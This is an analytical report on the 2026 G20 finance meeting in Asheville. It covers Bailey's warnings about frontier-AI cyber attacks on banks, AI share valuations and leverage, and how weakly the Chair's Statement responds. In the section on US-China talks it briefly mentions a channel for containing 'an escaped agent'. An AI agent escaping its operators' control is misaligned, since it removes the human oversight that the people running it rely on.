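Responsibility is divided even within one government. In Britain the Treasury leads on the resilience of the financial sector, while the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Britain's new regime for critical third parties lets financial regulators oversee outside firms whose services matter to the stability of the financial system. In July it was about to cover its first four firms. The regime gives regulators some influence over how a cloud company serves banks, but not over whether an AI developer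 releases a model to the public.

Still, the matter is worth raising with finance ministers because they control budgets, and a public institute that tests frontier models needs money for specialist staff and computing power. Their governments may also have to pay for some of the damage if a cyber attack sets off a financial crisis, so ministers have a reason to spend on prevention.

Finance ministers can also deal with one another across borders. A British regulator cannot order an American company to give British banks a model, but a British finance minister can raise the matter with the US Treasury Secretary. The US Treasury was already involved, since Bessent had called in bank heads over Mythos. It also co-chairs the G7's Cyber Expert Group with the Bank of England, and that group planned in July to expand its work on AI.

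Bailey can regularly raise his concerns about frontier AI with the finance ministers of most large economies at once, an opportunity few others with such concerns have. Those ministers have access to presidents and prime ministers, and the G20 finance track runs alongside preparations for the leaders' summit. Unlike Bailey, a head of government can make the finance, technology and security ministries work together.

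The first objection is that finance ministries seldom regulate AI developers and have few people who can judge whether a model is safe to release, so they may answer a broad request with only polite wording. The FSB would also need both American and Chinese authorities to agree to any guidance. Seeking that agreement would leave less time for work on patching and recovery, where FSB members do have power over banks.

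A financial approach could also protect some sectors better than others. Large banks might get early access to new models while hospitals and water companies waited, although attackers can use the same flaws against all of them. Bailey acknowledged to the committee that financial systems were only "a subset" of those at risk. Finance ministries are also poorly suited to assess other dangers from frontier models, such as help with making biological weapons.

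It made sense for Bailey to raise the matter with finance ministers, but not to expect them to settle it. Narrower requests would suit their powers better. For instance, ministers could fund testing institutes or negotiate early access for foreign banks and software suppliers.

### What the innovation ministers agreed in Chapel Hill

The G20 innovation ministers, who cover technology, were better placed to deal with model release. Their *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* of 2 September shows what G20 governments could agree on about AI in the same week. It is not a reply to Bailey's letter, which he had not addressed to them.

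The ministers repeatedly wrote of "secure and trustworthy" AI, mostly when discussing its use in public services. They did not define the phrase or explain how to check whether a model met it. The words "frontier" and "cyber" do not appear in their text.

The ministers' main policy commitments are the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which cover research, commercialisation and adoption. Testing comes under commercialisation, where they favoured "secure real-world testing and validation" to get products to market faster. On adoption, they wanted governments to apply each sector's existing rules where appropriate, and to keep new regulation for problems those rules cannot address. They also called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, while allowing for international discussions.

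None of this meets Bailey's request for worldwide safeguards on release, because the ministers left each country to make its own policy. The finance ministers in Asheville made no commitment on release either.

The innovation ministers also relied on the market, which is poorly suited to the cyber problem. They affirmed that consumers "will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through free competition. This may work for a customer who wants an accurate and reliable model, but in the invented example the customer is the attacker, who wants a model that is very good at finding flaws. The bank and its depositors suffer the harm without having chosen any model.

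Some passages do leave room for release safeguards. The ministers accepted regulation for new problems, and a government could treat the release of general-purpose models as one of these because existing sector rules do not cover it in most countries. The ministers also encouraged members to advance the science of measuring AI, which is needed for better tests. A government that already wanted safeguards could cite this language, but it does not require any government to adopt them.

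### National positions by late 2026

The EU had the most developed legal rules. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious large-scale risks, protect the models with adequate cyber security and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine developers that break these rules began in August 2026. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

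Britain relied more on testing by its AI Security Institute. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). The government was considering stronger protections through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, and ways to identify serious AI incidents and near misses. It also planned to build on two pilot schemes in which frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. Most of these measures are defensive, and Narayan's promise did not commit the government to a specific law on releasing models.

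China has had rules for generative AI services since August 2023. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules mostly concern content and apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do little to protect a foreign bank from an attacker abroad who downloads the published weights of a Chinese model.

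The United States had intervened in the release of Mythos without a general federal law on model release. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). His opposition makes a binding international agreement unlikely while he is in office, but it does not rule out testing or informal restrictions. Bailey did not want to start with formal regulation either, so their positions are closer than they first appear.

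The United States and China had also begun to discuss the risks directly. After a summit in September, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help the two governments contain an attack or an escaped agent, but it would not keep a dangerous model from reaching the public. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, so it was unclear whether the guardrails would apply to the release of models.

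## AI valuations, borrowing and the risk of a market correction

Bailey's August letter warns of a market risk that does not depend on anyone misusing AI. Investors have paid high prices for shares in AI companies, sometimes with borrowed money, and he fears that a fall in those prices could force sales that push them down further. In passages quoted by Richter (2026) in *AI, Leverage out the Wazoo, Sky-High Asset Prices, Private Credit, Interconnectedness*, Bailey calls rising leverage "a feature of a maturing financial cycle". Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold a larger investment than one's own funds would buy. He says it strengthens a rising market and deepens a falling one, "as recent weeks have demonstrated".

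Bailey's main point is that this borrowing combines with other weaknesses. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) reports his view that the increase in borrowing is only part of the problem, because it comes at a time when shares are expensive and a few companies dominate the market. Bailey singled out the growing cross-investment between AI companies and hyperscalers, the technology giants that own the largest data centres. The FSB's press release instead lists "AI-related optimism" at this point and leaves out cross-investment. Companies that own parts of one another and buy one another's products stay linked even if optimism fades within a week.

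### Overvalued, concentrated and leveraged markets

A market is overvalued when share prices are too high for the profits that companies will earn. Nobody knows those profits in advance, so overvaluation is partly a matter of opinion. It can also end without a correction, if prices stay flat for a few years while profits catch up.

In a concentrated market, a few companies make up much of the total value. Even if their shares are fairly priced, bad news about them affects almost every investor, including people who bought an index fund to spread their risk.

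In a leveraged market, many investors have bought shares with borrowed money. When prices fall, lenders can force them to sell, even if their shares are cheap and spread across many companies.

Bailey worries about the combination because investors whose lenders want their money back have to sell when prices fall, while those without debts can wait for a recovery. If most borrowers own shares in the same few companies, they will have to sell them at the same time, and if those shares were already expensive, the price may have to fall a long way before others want to buy.

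### How borrowing turns a fall into forced sales

Lenders who finance share purchases usually set a maintenance margin, the minimum percentage of the holding's value that must belong to the investor. In the following invented example, the maintenance margin is 25 percent and share prices fall by 20 percent.

| | Light borrower | Heavy borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Own money | 100 | 100 |
| Borrowed money | 100 | 200 |
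| Shares before the fall | 200 | 300 |
| Shares after the fall | 160 | 240 |
| Own money left | 60 | 40 |
| Own money as a share of the holding | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| Shares the investor must sell | 0 | 80 |

The heavy borrower sells shares worth 80 and repays 80 of the loan. This leaves shares worth 160 and a debt of 120, so the borrower's own 40 is exactly 25 percent of the holding. Paying in 20 in cash would also satisfy the lender, but many investors have no spare cash when the whole market falls.

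The sale itself can push prices down. If many heavy borrowers sell at once and prices drop another 5 percent, this investor's shares are worth 152 and the investor's own money falls to 32, so the investor must sell another 24 worth of shares. The light borrower doesn't have to sell until prices have fallen by a third from where they started, and an investor with no debt never has to.

Whether forced selling starts can depend on how concentrated the holding is in AI companies. The heavy borrower breaches the margin once the holding has lost about 11 percent. Suppose this investor owns an index fund with a quarter of its value in AI companies. If AI shares fall by 40 percent and other shares do not move, the fund loses 10 percent and the lender does nothing. If AI companies make up half the fund, it loses 20 percent and the investor has to sell.

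### Who is borrowing

Bailey named leveraged exchange-traded funds, hedge funds, and momentum investors, who buy what has recently risen and sell what has fallen. In *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, Randall (2026) notes that small investors as well as professionals now use leveraged strategies.

A leveraged exchange-traded fund aims for a multiple of an index's daily return, typically by borrowing or using derivatives, and must adjust its exposure every day to maintain that multiple. For example, a hypothetical fund with $100 of investors' money that aims for twice the daily return needs $200 of exposure. If the index falls by 10 percent, the exposure shrinks to $180 and the investors' money to $80. The fund then needs only $160 of exposure, so it must sell $20. If the index had risen by 10 percent instead, the fund would have had to buy $20. The fund's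 own rules require these trades, so it has to sell in a falling market even if no lender demands repayment.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, puts leveraged share funds in the United States at around $200 billion, against around $15 trillion in ordinary share funds. The leveraged funds could force large sales despite their size. If the $200 billion were all investors' money in funds that double the daily return, a 5 percent fall in share prices would require roughly $20 billion of sales in one day. The Bank sees a similarity to conditions before the sharp sell-off in summer 2024, when such mechanisms added substantially to price swings.

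Hedge funds borrow mainly from prime brokers, the divisions of large banks that lend them cash and securities. The Bank of England reported that hedge funds' share-related balances with prime brokers had grown by around 40 percent in a year to a record level. Some of that growth may reflect higher share prices, since a more valuable portfolio supports a larger loan. Market participants also told the Bank that hedge funds had concentrated their holdings in a few sectors, such as semiconductors. That concentration is more worrying than the 40 percent growth because it means hedge funds are investing borrowed money in the AI boom.

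Bailey's argument is about investors who borrow to own shares, not AI companies that borrow to build data centres. The two are easily confused. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)*, for instance, describes the borrowing in his warning as money to fund the AI boom. Both kinds of debt are growing, but the risks differ. A fund can face a margin call within a day of a fall in prices, while a company with a ten-year bond gets into difficulty only when it cannot pay the interest or find new lenders.

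### Cross-investment among AI companies

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends $8 billion of it on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company can report $8 billion of extra revenue, and its shares may rise. The developer can point to its rapid growth when it next raises money, which may increase the value of the cloud company's stake. The cloud company also orders more chips to serve the developer, so the chip maker's sales rise too.

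The developer really uses the computers, and suppliers in many industries help their customers pay, so the arrangement isn't necessarily improper. But the $8 billion came from the seller, so it is little evidence of what people outside the arrangement will pay for AI. The investment will have been a good one if the developer's own customers eventually spend enough. Otherwise, the cloud company loses a customer and part of its stake at the same time, and the chip maker loses orders.

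The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* calls this circular financing and warns that AI companies' revenue forecasts may reflect it. The risk is greater because much of the industry depends on the spending plans of five hyperscalers: Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns that circular financing makes the industry's underlying demand hard to gauge, and that overlapping ownership and mutual promises to buy and lend make its finances opaque.

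Cross-investment can therefore support high valuations by making profits look safer than they are. It also concentrates risk, so an investor who owns shares in a chip maker, a cloud company and an AI developer is less diversified than the three names suggest. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) notes that these links could carry a shock across markets and borders.

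The companies' borrowing is another source of risk. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England expected about half of the spending on AI infrastructure to come from outside finance, mostly debt. Analysts' forecasts of hyperscalers' investment in 2028 later rose from less than $600 billion to more than $1 trillion by July 2026, according to the Bank. By November the Bank estimated that hyperscalers would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments (such as leases and guarantees not recorded as debt) at more than $4 trillion.

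Much of the debt so far runs for more than ten years and pays for buildings. A data centre can become outdated much sooner if it cannot support the latest chips, and lenders would then have a claim on a building that earns less than they expected. It is unclear how quickly the chips themselves lose value, because shortages have kept older ones in demand.

### How high and how concentrated prices are

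Analysts often judge share prices with the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, which divides the price by average profits over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. The inverse of this ratio is a yield, which they can compare with the return on government bonds. For example, if shares cost 40 times average profits, the yield is 2.5 percent. If safe government bonds pay 2 percent after inflation, investors get only half a percentage point extra for the risk of owning shares.

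In July, the Bank of England found that this extra yield on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was approaching levels last seen in the dot-com bubble around 2000. When the Bank removed the 30 shares most affected by AI, the extra yield on the rest was still around its lowest since 2007, so AI cannot fully explain the high prices. A correction that began with AI shares would reach other expensive shares.

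AI companies made up around half of the S&P 500's value in June 2026, up from around a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 is about half of the value of all the world's listed shares, so American AI companies alone account for roughly a quarter of the global total. This count is generous because the Bank based its list on the holdings of AI-themed investment funds, which usually include companies with large businesses outside AI. Alphabet, for example, which the Bank names as part of the AI supply chain, also has a large advertising business. Still, investors now value many of these companies largely on their AI prospects, so their shares could fall together even if their older businesses did well.

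The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, rose 97 percent between the start of the year and late June.

### The case that profits support the prices

Ten-year average profits are a poor guide to a company whose profits have multiplied in two or three years. Nvidia has become one of the most profitable companies in the world by selling AI chips. Few companies in the dot-com bubble earned comparable profits. The Bank of England attributed part of the rise in share prices in the first half of 2026 to continuing good news about profits. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) attributes the rally that the war interrupted to surging profits in many sectors as well as to investment by large technology firms.

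Most hyperscalers also entered the boom with little debt and very good credit ratings, and the Bank of England reports that investors absorbed their new bonds easily. The Bank accepts that forecasts of strong long-term growth underpin AI share prices and that traditional valuation measures typically miss this. *All chips in!* (2025), an earlier analysis by Bank staff, says that AI's economic impact might justify the valuations but that the outcome is uncertain.

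This is a serious argument, but it is stronger for Nvidia than for its customers. Nvidia's profits prove that other companies are spending heavily on its chips, but not that those companies will earn the money back. Some of the spending may also come out of the circular arrangements described above. Even when the Bank compared S&P 500 prices with the profits analysts forecast for three years ahead, shares offered an unusually small extra return. The ECB concludes that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

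AI could also succeed and still disappoint investors. On 9 November Bailey said that AI investment was helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected, but that it posed risks to financial stability if markets overvalued the returns or if profits arrived late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Late profits are a particular problem for borrowers. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares can lose money if a margin call forces a sale before the profits arrive, and a data centre owner has to pay interest in the meantime.

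The data available in late 2026 are not enough to determine whether AI shares are overpriced. Bailey's warning holds even if prices are only uncertain, because borrowing and concentration would lead to much larger losses if forecasts proved wrong.

### From a fall in shares to a financial crisis

A large fall in share prices makes people poorer but does not necessarily endanger the financial system. Staff at the Bank of England examined a hypothetical correction in which American shares fall by 45 percent over six quarters and the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output would fall by 2.2 percentage points. Higher borrowing costs for companies would cause about half of that fall, and lower share prices about 36 percent. British banks had coped with conditions at least as bad in past stress tests.

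The Bank concluded that a fall in shares alone would be unlikely to threaten British financial stability directly. In its hypothetical correction, the markets for American and British government bonds kept working well. The Bank noted that the consequences could have been more significant if those markets had failed too. Bailey chairs the committee responsible for the report, which helps to explain why his August letter returns to his April worry about several weaknesses causing trouble at once.

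Losses on shares could spread to government bonds most directly through hedge funds. A fund that loses money on chip shares and has to repay a lender may sell government bonds rather than the shares, because the bonds are usually easier to sell. Bailey warned that some of the leveraged hedge funds increasingly active in the stock market also hold government debt. Their sales could lead other investors to sell government bonds at the same time, which had worried him in April. Governments had also been issuing a lot of debt, and at shorter maturities, so they needed to find buyers more often.

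Expectations about AI also connect the share and government bond markets. According to the Bank of England, investors expect AI to speed up economic growth, which would make government debt easier to bear. If they lost faith in AI, they might mark down both shares and the bonds of heavily indebted governments. That would surprise the many people who hold government bonds because they expect them to keep their value when shares fall.

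The ECB warns that losses from a correction in AI-related assets could reach euro area banks through their close links with investment funds and other non-bank firms, though it does not consider the banks materially exposed to such a correction.

### Markets after the letter

Between the letter and early December, AI shares swung sharply without causing a crisis. On 12 October Bailey again listed AI among the risks to the financial system, alongside volatile government bonds and private credit, Basar reports. The largest fall came in the week of 16 November, when the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Prices had partly recovered by 26 November, according to Morningstar. Nvidia led the swings despite its strong profits.

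Events in the autumn partly tested Bailey's argument. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) records repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn, and finds that weaknesses the Bank had already identified amplified some market moves. Hedge funds that cut their borrowing added to the fall in share prices, and probably also to a rise in French government bond yields. Bailey had described this kind of forced or hurried selling. But the trouble did not spread far between markets, British government bonds traded normally, and the British financial system held up.

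Even so, the Bank judged that increasingly complex and circular financing had made stress in one area more likely to spread to another. The autumn's falls were also much smaller and shorter than the 45 percent fall its staff had examined, so they are weak evidence of how hedge funds and their lenders would behave in a real crash.

### What had changed since October 2025

Bailey had already warned the G20 about asset prices in a letter that the FSB (2025) published for the October 2025 meeting. He wrote that prices might no longer fit the uncertain economic and political outlook, and that markets were therefore exposed to a "disorderly adjustment". The title of Reuters' report on the letter, *G20 risk watchdog warns of potential for financial market crash* (2025), used the stronger word "crash".

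Bailey warned of a "disorderly adjustment" in 2025 and a "disorderly correction" in August 2026, but his reasoning was quite different. In 2025 he thought prices looked too high given the state of the world, and he did not connect them with AI or with borrowing by investors. A separate paragraph covered financial firms' adoption of AI and their dependence on outside suppliers. By August 2026 he described how a fall in prices would grow, who would have to sell, and why the valuations of AI companies might fall together.

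The IMF made part of this case in October 2025, when it warned of historic concentration in some parts of the market and noted that abrupt falls had followed past technology booms. That same month, Bank of England staff compared some American valuations with those at the dot-com peak. The FSB was therefore late to put AI at the centre of its market warning, although the rapid growth in leverage that it stressed in August was more recent.

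Neither letter gives a date for a correction, and investors who sold after the 2025 warning would probably have regretted it for some time. By late June 2026 the S&P 500 had risen around 10 percent since the Bank of England's December report, despite the conflict in the Middle East, so a finance minister could reasonably have discounted another warning about high prices. Ministers could act on the newer argument about leverage, because regulators can ask banks how much they lend to hedge funds and on what terms. However, the Asheville Chair's Statement did not mention valuations.

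## What ministers discussed and what the Chair's Statement says about AI

The US presidency wanted the Asheville meeting to focus on economic growth. American officials called the theme "back to basics", according to IANS's *Finance chiefs descend on Asheville for G20* (2026), and argued that lasting prosperity needs abundant resources, resilient supply chains, private investment and rules that let companies expand. AI fit this agenda better as an investment opportunity than as a reason for new safeguards, because the hosts counted excessive regulation among the main obstacles to growth.

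### Growth, trade and Iran

The hosts had worked on the growth agenda for months. In April the ministers and governors identified obstacles to growth such as heavy regulation, too little investment and gaps in workers' skills, according to SKNVibes' *G20 Finance Ministers to Tackle Global Growth, Debt and Financial Risks* (2026). Business representatives discussed growth with the deputies in May, and IANS expected around 20 to come to Asheville. It named companies including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, the drug maker Eli Lilly and the tractor manufacturer Deere, but no AI developer or cloud company. The two banks would have to defend themselves against the attacks Bailey described, so a banker could have raised cyber risk, but the hosts wanted the executives to point out practical barriers to investment.

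The main dispute was about trade. The finance meeting "clearly focused on China", according to AsiaOne's *G20 finance chiefs except China back action on distorted trade* (2026). China's exports in July were 23.9 percent higher than a year earlier. Bessent said he had warned other governments that American tariffs would divert Chinese goods to their markets, and that he had been right. Washington, meanwhile, argued for a hands-off approach to AI regulation at the parallel meeting of commerce ministers and business leaders.

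Several ministers also criticized the hosts. Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, blamed the Iran war and American tariffs for much of the uncertainty holding back the world economy. Euronews' *G20 finance chiefs gather in North Carolina with Iran sanctions and tariffs* (2026) points out that the United States was pressing its allies to help isolate Iran financially while imposing tariffs on several of them. The United States had also invited Russia's finance minister, who attended for the first time since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said this had caused "a lot of discomfort around the table".

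Investors were selling government bonds around the world as the ministers met. Japan's ten-year yield reached 3 percent for the first time since 1996. Bailey had warned in April and August that government bond markets were fragile. AsiaOne attributes the sell-off to inflation, possible interest rate rises and weak public finances, and does not connect it with AI.

### The public record on AI

Little is public about what the ministers and governors said about AI in the G20 sessions. They met in private, and Kirton reports that the United States refused accreditation to US-based reporters from the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* and to Bloomberg correspondents from several countries. Jiji Press's *G20 Finance Leaders Kick Off Meeting in U.S* (2026) reports that the first day was mainly about risks from the Middle East and growth led by private companies. Japan's finance minister,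 Satsuki Katayama, stressed the need to balance regulatory reform with appropriate financial regulation, but Jiji Press does not connect her remark with AI. Neither Jiji Press nor the Associated Press reports any exchange about Bailey's letter, so it is unclear whether the ministers discussed his warnings in the G20 sessions.

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met separately in Asheville on 31 August, and their main subjects included advanced AI models, the world economy and Ukraine. Jiji Press reports that they also "confirmed" the financial risks posed by the spread of AI, but does not give anyone's remarks or mention a decision. Bailey belongs to this group as governor of the Bank of England, so he could reach its members directly as well as through his letter.

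Katayama's earlier statements give some idea of what the G7 had been discussing. In May she told her G7 counterparts that Mythos and other frontier models were making remarkable progress, and stressed the importance of prompt patching, according to a transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). The next day she said the G7 had agreed to exchange more information among experts and to identify best practices, according to the agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026).

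By July she had a more practical concern. Advanced models might find many flaws at once, she said in an interview, so banks and other financial firms should work out which repairs to make first. Jiji Press' *Japan's Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026) adds that the G7 planned to discuss criteria for this. Common criteria would help banks in different countries choose among the same patches. The G7 may have continued this work in Asheville, but the published accounts do not confirm it.

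At the closing press conference, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi would discuss AI policy later that month and that more guardrails were needed to stop "non-state actors" from building their own models (Hussein and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent says 19 finance ministers agreed 'cheap exports' are unsustainable*). He presumably meant criminals and terrorists, since the leading American developers are private companies and so also non-state actors. His concern is narrower than Bailey's because it leaves out criminals who use models that large companies have released.

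Bessent also said that AI companies had done a "horrendous job of explaining themselves to the American people" and would have to convince the public that the benefits would not go to a small group. This comment was about public support for AI, which has little to do with cyber attacks or overpriced shares, but his remarks on guardrails went further than anything in the statement he issued that day.

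### Seven sentences on AI

The Chair's Statement mentions AI in seven sentences across five of its 17 paragraphs. The choice of verb matters a great deal in such texts. Ministers who "welcome" something approve of it, and those who "recognise" it accept that it is true or important. If they "look forward to" a report, they expect somebody else to finish it. They promise to act themselves only when they "commit".

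| Paragraph | Subject of the sentence | Wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Investment in AI, its risks, and its use for cyber resilience | "welcome", "recognizing" | Approval of the potential benefits; acceptance that addressing the risks is important |
| 6 | How central banks interpret growth | "will aim to" | A statement of intent |
| 7 | AI as a general-purpose technology | "recognize" | Acceptance of a description |
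| 7 | Which economies will grow fastest | "will likely" | A forecast |
| 7 | AI, energy and infrastructure as aids to growth | "will help" | A forecast |
| 15 | The FSB's Sound Practices | "look forward to" | Expectation of another body's work |
| 17 | Fraudsters who use AI | "are encouraged by" | Approval of another body's work |

None of the seven sentences contains a commitment in the strict sense. Elsewhere in the statement, the ministers commit to policy actions that encourage small and medium-sized businesses (paragraph 9) and to advancing "responsible and effective regulatory and supervisory frameworks" for digital finance, including digital assets (paragraph 16). They were therefore willing to promise regulatory work on a new technology, at least when it was a priority of the presidency.

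Paragraph 5 comes closest to Bailey's warnings. In it, the ministers welcome the potential of investment in AI, computing and digital infrastructure to raise productivity, and recognise the importance of addressing risks, "including potential financial sector and other sector-specific risks". This phrase could cover everything in the August letter, but someone who had not read the letter could not tell whether the ministers meant a cyber attack, a biased lending decision or a fall in share prices.

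The same sentence contains the statement's only use of the word "cyber". There the ministers recognise the importance of using AI to strengthen cyber resilience, but they do not mention Bailey's main concern, that AI also helps attackers.

In **paragraph 6**, on monetary policy, the ministers and governors write that, as AI changes the economy, central banks will aim to judge carefully whether growth comes from a greater capacity to produce or from a change in demand. Suppose output grows by 4 percent when a central bank expected 2 percent. If AI has enabled companies to produce 4 percent more with the same workers, supply has kept up with spending and prices need not rise faster. But if capacity has grown by only 2 percent and the extra spending has gone into building data centres, companies will compete for the same electricians and power supplies, so prices will rise faster and the central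 bank may have to raise interest rates.

This is hard to judge while it is happening. *G20 ministers fail to agree on a unanimous communique* (Kanth, 2026) quotes an analyst who calls the passage "technologically naive" because AI affects capacity and demand at the same time. That is a good reason to expect mistakes, but the governors said only that central banks would "aim to" tell the two apart, and Kanth's quotation omits those words. Although the ministers did not make the connection, the judgement also matters for Bailey's market warning, since a central bank that raised rates would make borrowing more expensive for hedge funds and data centre owners.

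**Paragraph 7** contains the most about AI and is the most enthusiastic. The ministers recognise AI as a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention such as electricity that changes many industries at once. They write that economies that embrace its "responsible development, adoption, and diffusion" will probably set the pace of global growth. They use "responsible" again in the paragraph's other forecast, about AI as an aid to growth, without explaining what responsibility requires.

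The sentence presents responsible development as a way to grow faster than other countries, although "development" could be read to include how companies build and test their models. Bailey wanted countries to have protocols because one country's lax release of a model can harm banks everywhere, but a government could accept paragraph 7 in full without having one.

**Paragraph 15** is about financial regulation. The ministers support the FSB's work and look forward to the final version of its Sound Practices on how financial institutions adopt AI. They do not promise to apply the practices, which would have been premature while the FSB was still revising them. They also affirm their "commitment to addressing potential financial sector vulnerabilities". This general backing is useful to Bailey because it could cover hedge funds' borrowing or dependence on cloud companies, but the ministers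 give no example, action or deadline.

The ministers also attach a condition to their backing for regulators. In paragraph 9 they call on international standard-setting bodies to support innovation led by private companies and to accept that standards should be "well-calibrated and fit-for-purpose". The paragraph does not mention AI, but a company opposing a new AI standard could quote it.

**Paragraph 17** is the only one that presents AI as a tool for criminals. The ministers are encouraged by the Financial Action Task Force's renewed focus on fraud, especially from scam compounds and from fraudsters who exploit AI. A fraudster might use AI to imitate a relative's voice and persuade someone to transfer their savings. The bank's systems still work, and the customer or the bank bears the loss. Bailey's letter describes a different problem, in which an attacker disables the bank's systems,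 so customers who have done nothing wrong cannot use their money.

CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026) describes these passages as balancing innovation and safety. Its title fits the passages on fraud and digital assets better than those on AI, where the ministers ask for no new safeguard. Kanth, writing for the Third World Network, complains that the ministers ignored the effects of data centres and the loss of jobs. Analysts who spoke to Kanth thought the enthusiasm for AI excessive. Kanth is hostile to the whole statement, but is right about these omissions.

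### The letter and the statement compared

Out-Law News' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder* quotes Bailey's main requests at length, and the FSB press release summarises his market warnings. The table compares these requests and warnings with what the ministers wrote.

| Subject | Bailey's letter | Chair's Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk | Firms should manage vulnerabilities better and prepare for disruption at many firms at once | Recognises that AI can strengthen cyber resilience; no mention of attackers using AI to break into systems |
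| Third-party providers | Critical technology suppliers should be resilient | No mention |
| Recovery | Firms should be able to restore critical systems and data from bare metal | No mention |
| Model release | Governments should support safe and responsible release and deployment as a priority | No mention of release; "responsible" development and adoption as a source of growth |
| Valuations | Prices look stretched, particularly for AI-related investments | No mention; welcomes the potential of AI investment |
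| Leverage | Borrowing in share and bond markets could deepen a correction | No mention by name; a general commitment to address vulnerabilities |

The Chair's Statement does not mention the letter or frontier models. It uses the word "leverage" only as a verb, in the passage about using AI for cyber resilience. Paragraph 10 includes the phrase "potential risks of disorderly adjustment", which Bailey had used about asset prices in 2025, but applies it to trade imbalances.

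In paragraph 15, the ministers renew their support for the FSB's Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes, which are standards for closing or restructuring a failing financial institution so that its losses do not bring down others. These standards would help if a cyber attack had made a bank insolvent, but they would not help the bank with recovery work such as rebuilding its computers or finding out how much money each customer had.

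The ministers also didn't give the FSB a task, which would have been an easy way to respond. They did give tasks to other bodies on other subjects. They asked the IMF for more detailed scenarios of trade imbalances, including the costs of doing nothing, and called on the Financial Action Task Force to act on virtual assets "as a priority". The FSB had said that it was looking at what it could do about frontier AI. The ministers could have added a sentence asking it to report back by the Miami summit, which would have given that work a deadline.

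### What China objected to

None of China's four objections, to paragraphs 4, 10, 11 and 13, concerned AI. According to Kirton, China opposed the phrase "non-market policies", which Western governments use for subsidies and other state support, and a request for the IMF and the OECD to collect better data on such policies. It also opposed any mention of critical minerals, and a line expressing "solidarity" over the Common Framework, the G20's procedure for restructuring poor countries' debts, many of which are owed to China.

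The objection to paragraph 4 is more surprising, because Bessent said he and his Chinese counterparts agreed that goods should flow freely through the Strait of Hormuz. But the paragraph calls for free, safe and predictable navigation through the strait "and worldwide", and Kirton thinks China was worried about the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea.

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, told Reuters that she believed China recognised the need to act on imbalances but wanted other countries to act too, for instance the United States by reducing its budget deficit. Kirton offers two further reasons for the deadlock. Chinese officials may have left any concessions to Xi, who was due to meet Trump later in September, and the United States may have insisted on its own wording.

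Every G20 member in the room, including China, agreed to the AI passages. South Africa was not invited. The agreement has some value because the passages acknowledge financial risks, but it also suggests how little they require. Governments that disagree sharply about regulating AI can all agree that it is important and that they should address its risks.

### One commitment out of 41

The G20 Research Group counts the commitments in each G20 text and sorts them by subject. Kirton reports 41 commitments in the Asheville statement. Macroeconomic policy has the most, with 18, followed by financial regulation with six, labour with five and development with four. Digitalisation has three, including one on AI and another related to it.

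Kirton does not quote the AI commitments, but he mentions four commitments in the paragraph on crime, terrorism, weapons proliferation and "digital AI", which must be paragraph 17. At least one of the two AI commitments is therefore probably about fraud. His count evidently includes sentences without the word "commit", because no sentence about AI contains it. Even by this generous method, at most two of the 41 commitments are about AI, and nothing in the count suggests that either covers model release or AI-enabled cyber attacks.

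The number of commitments is a limited measure, since one firm promise can matter more than ten vague ones. Kirton rates only six of the 41 commitments as ambitious and their overall ambition as low. So the mildness of the AI passages was partly typical of the whole statement. The exceptions were the paragraphs on trade imbalances, where the ministers said which countries should do what, although they did not name China.

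### Earlier G20 and G7 texts

The finance track had considered AI before the Asheville meeting. In October 2025, under South Africa's presidency, members "noted" a paper on the effects of technology and AI on productivity and growth as populations age and people migrate, according to the G20's *Chair's Summary* (2025). Noting a paper is weaker than welcoming it, as members did with two others in the same passage. The FSB also delivered a report to that meeting on monitoring AI adoption in finance and the vulnerabilities it creates.

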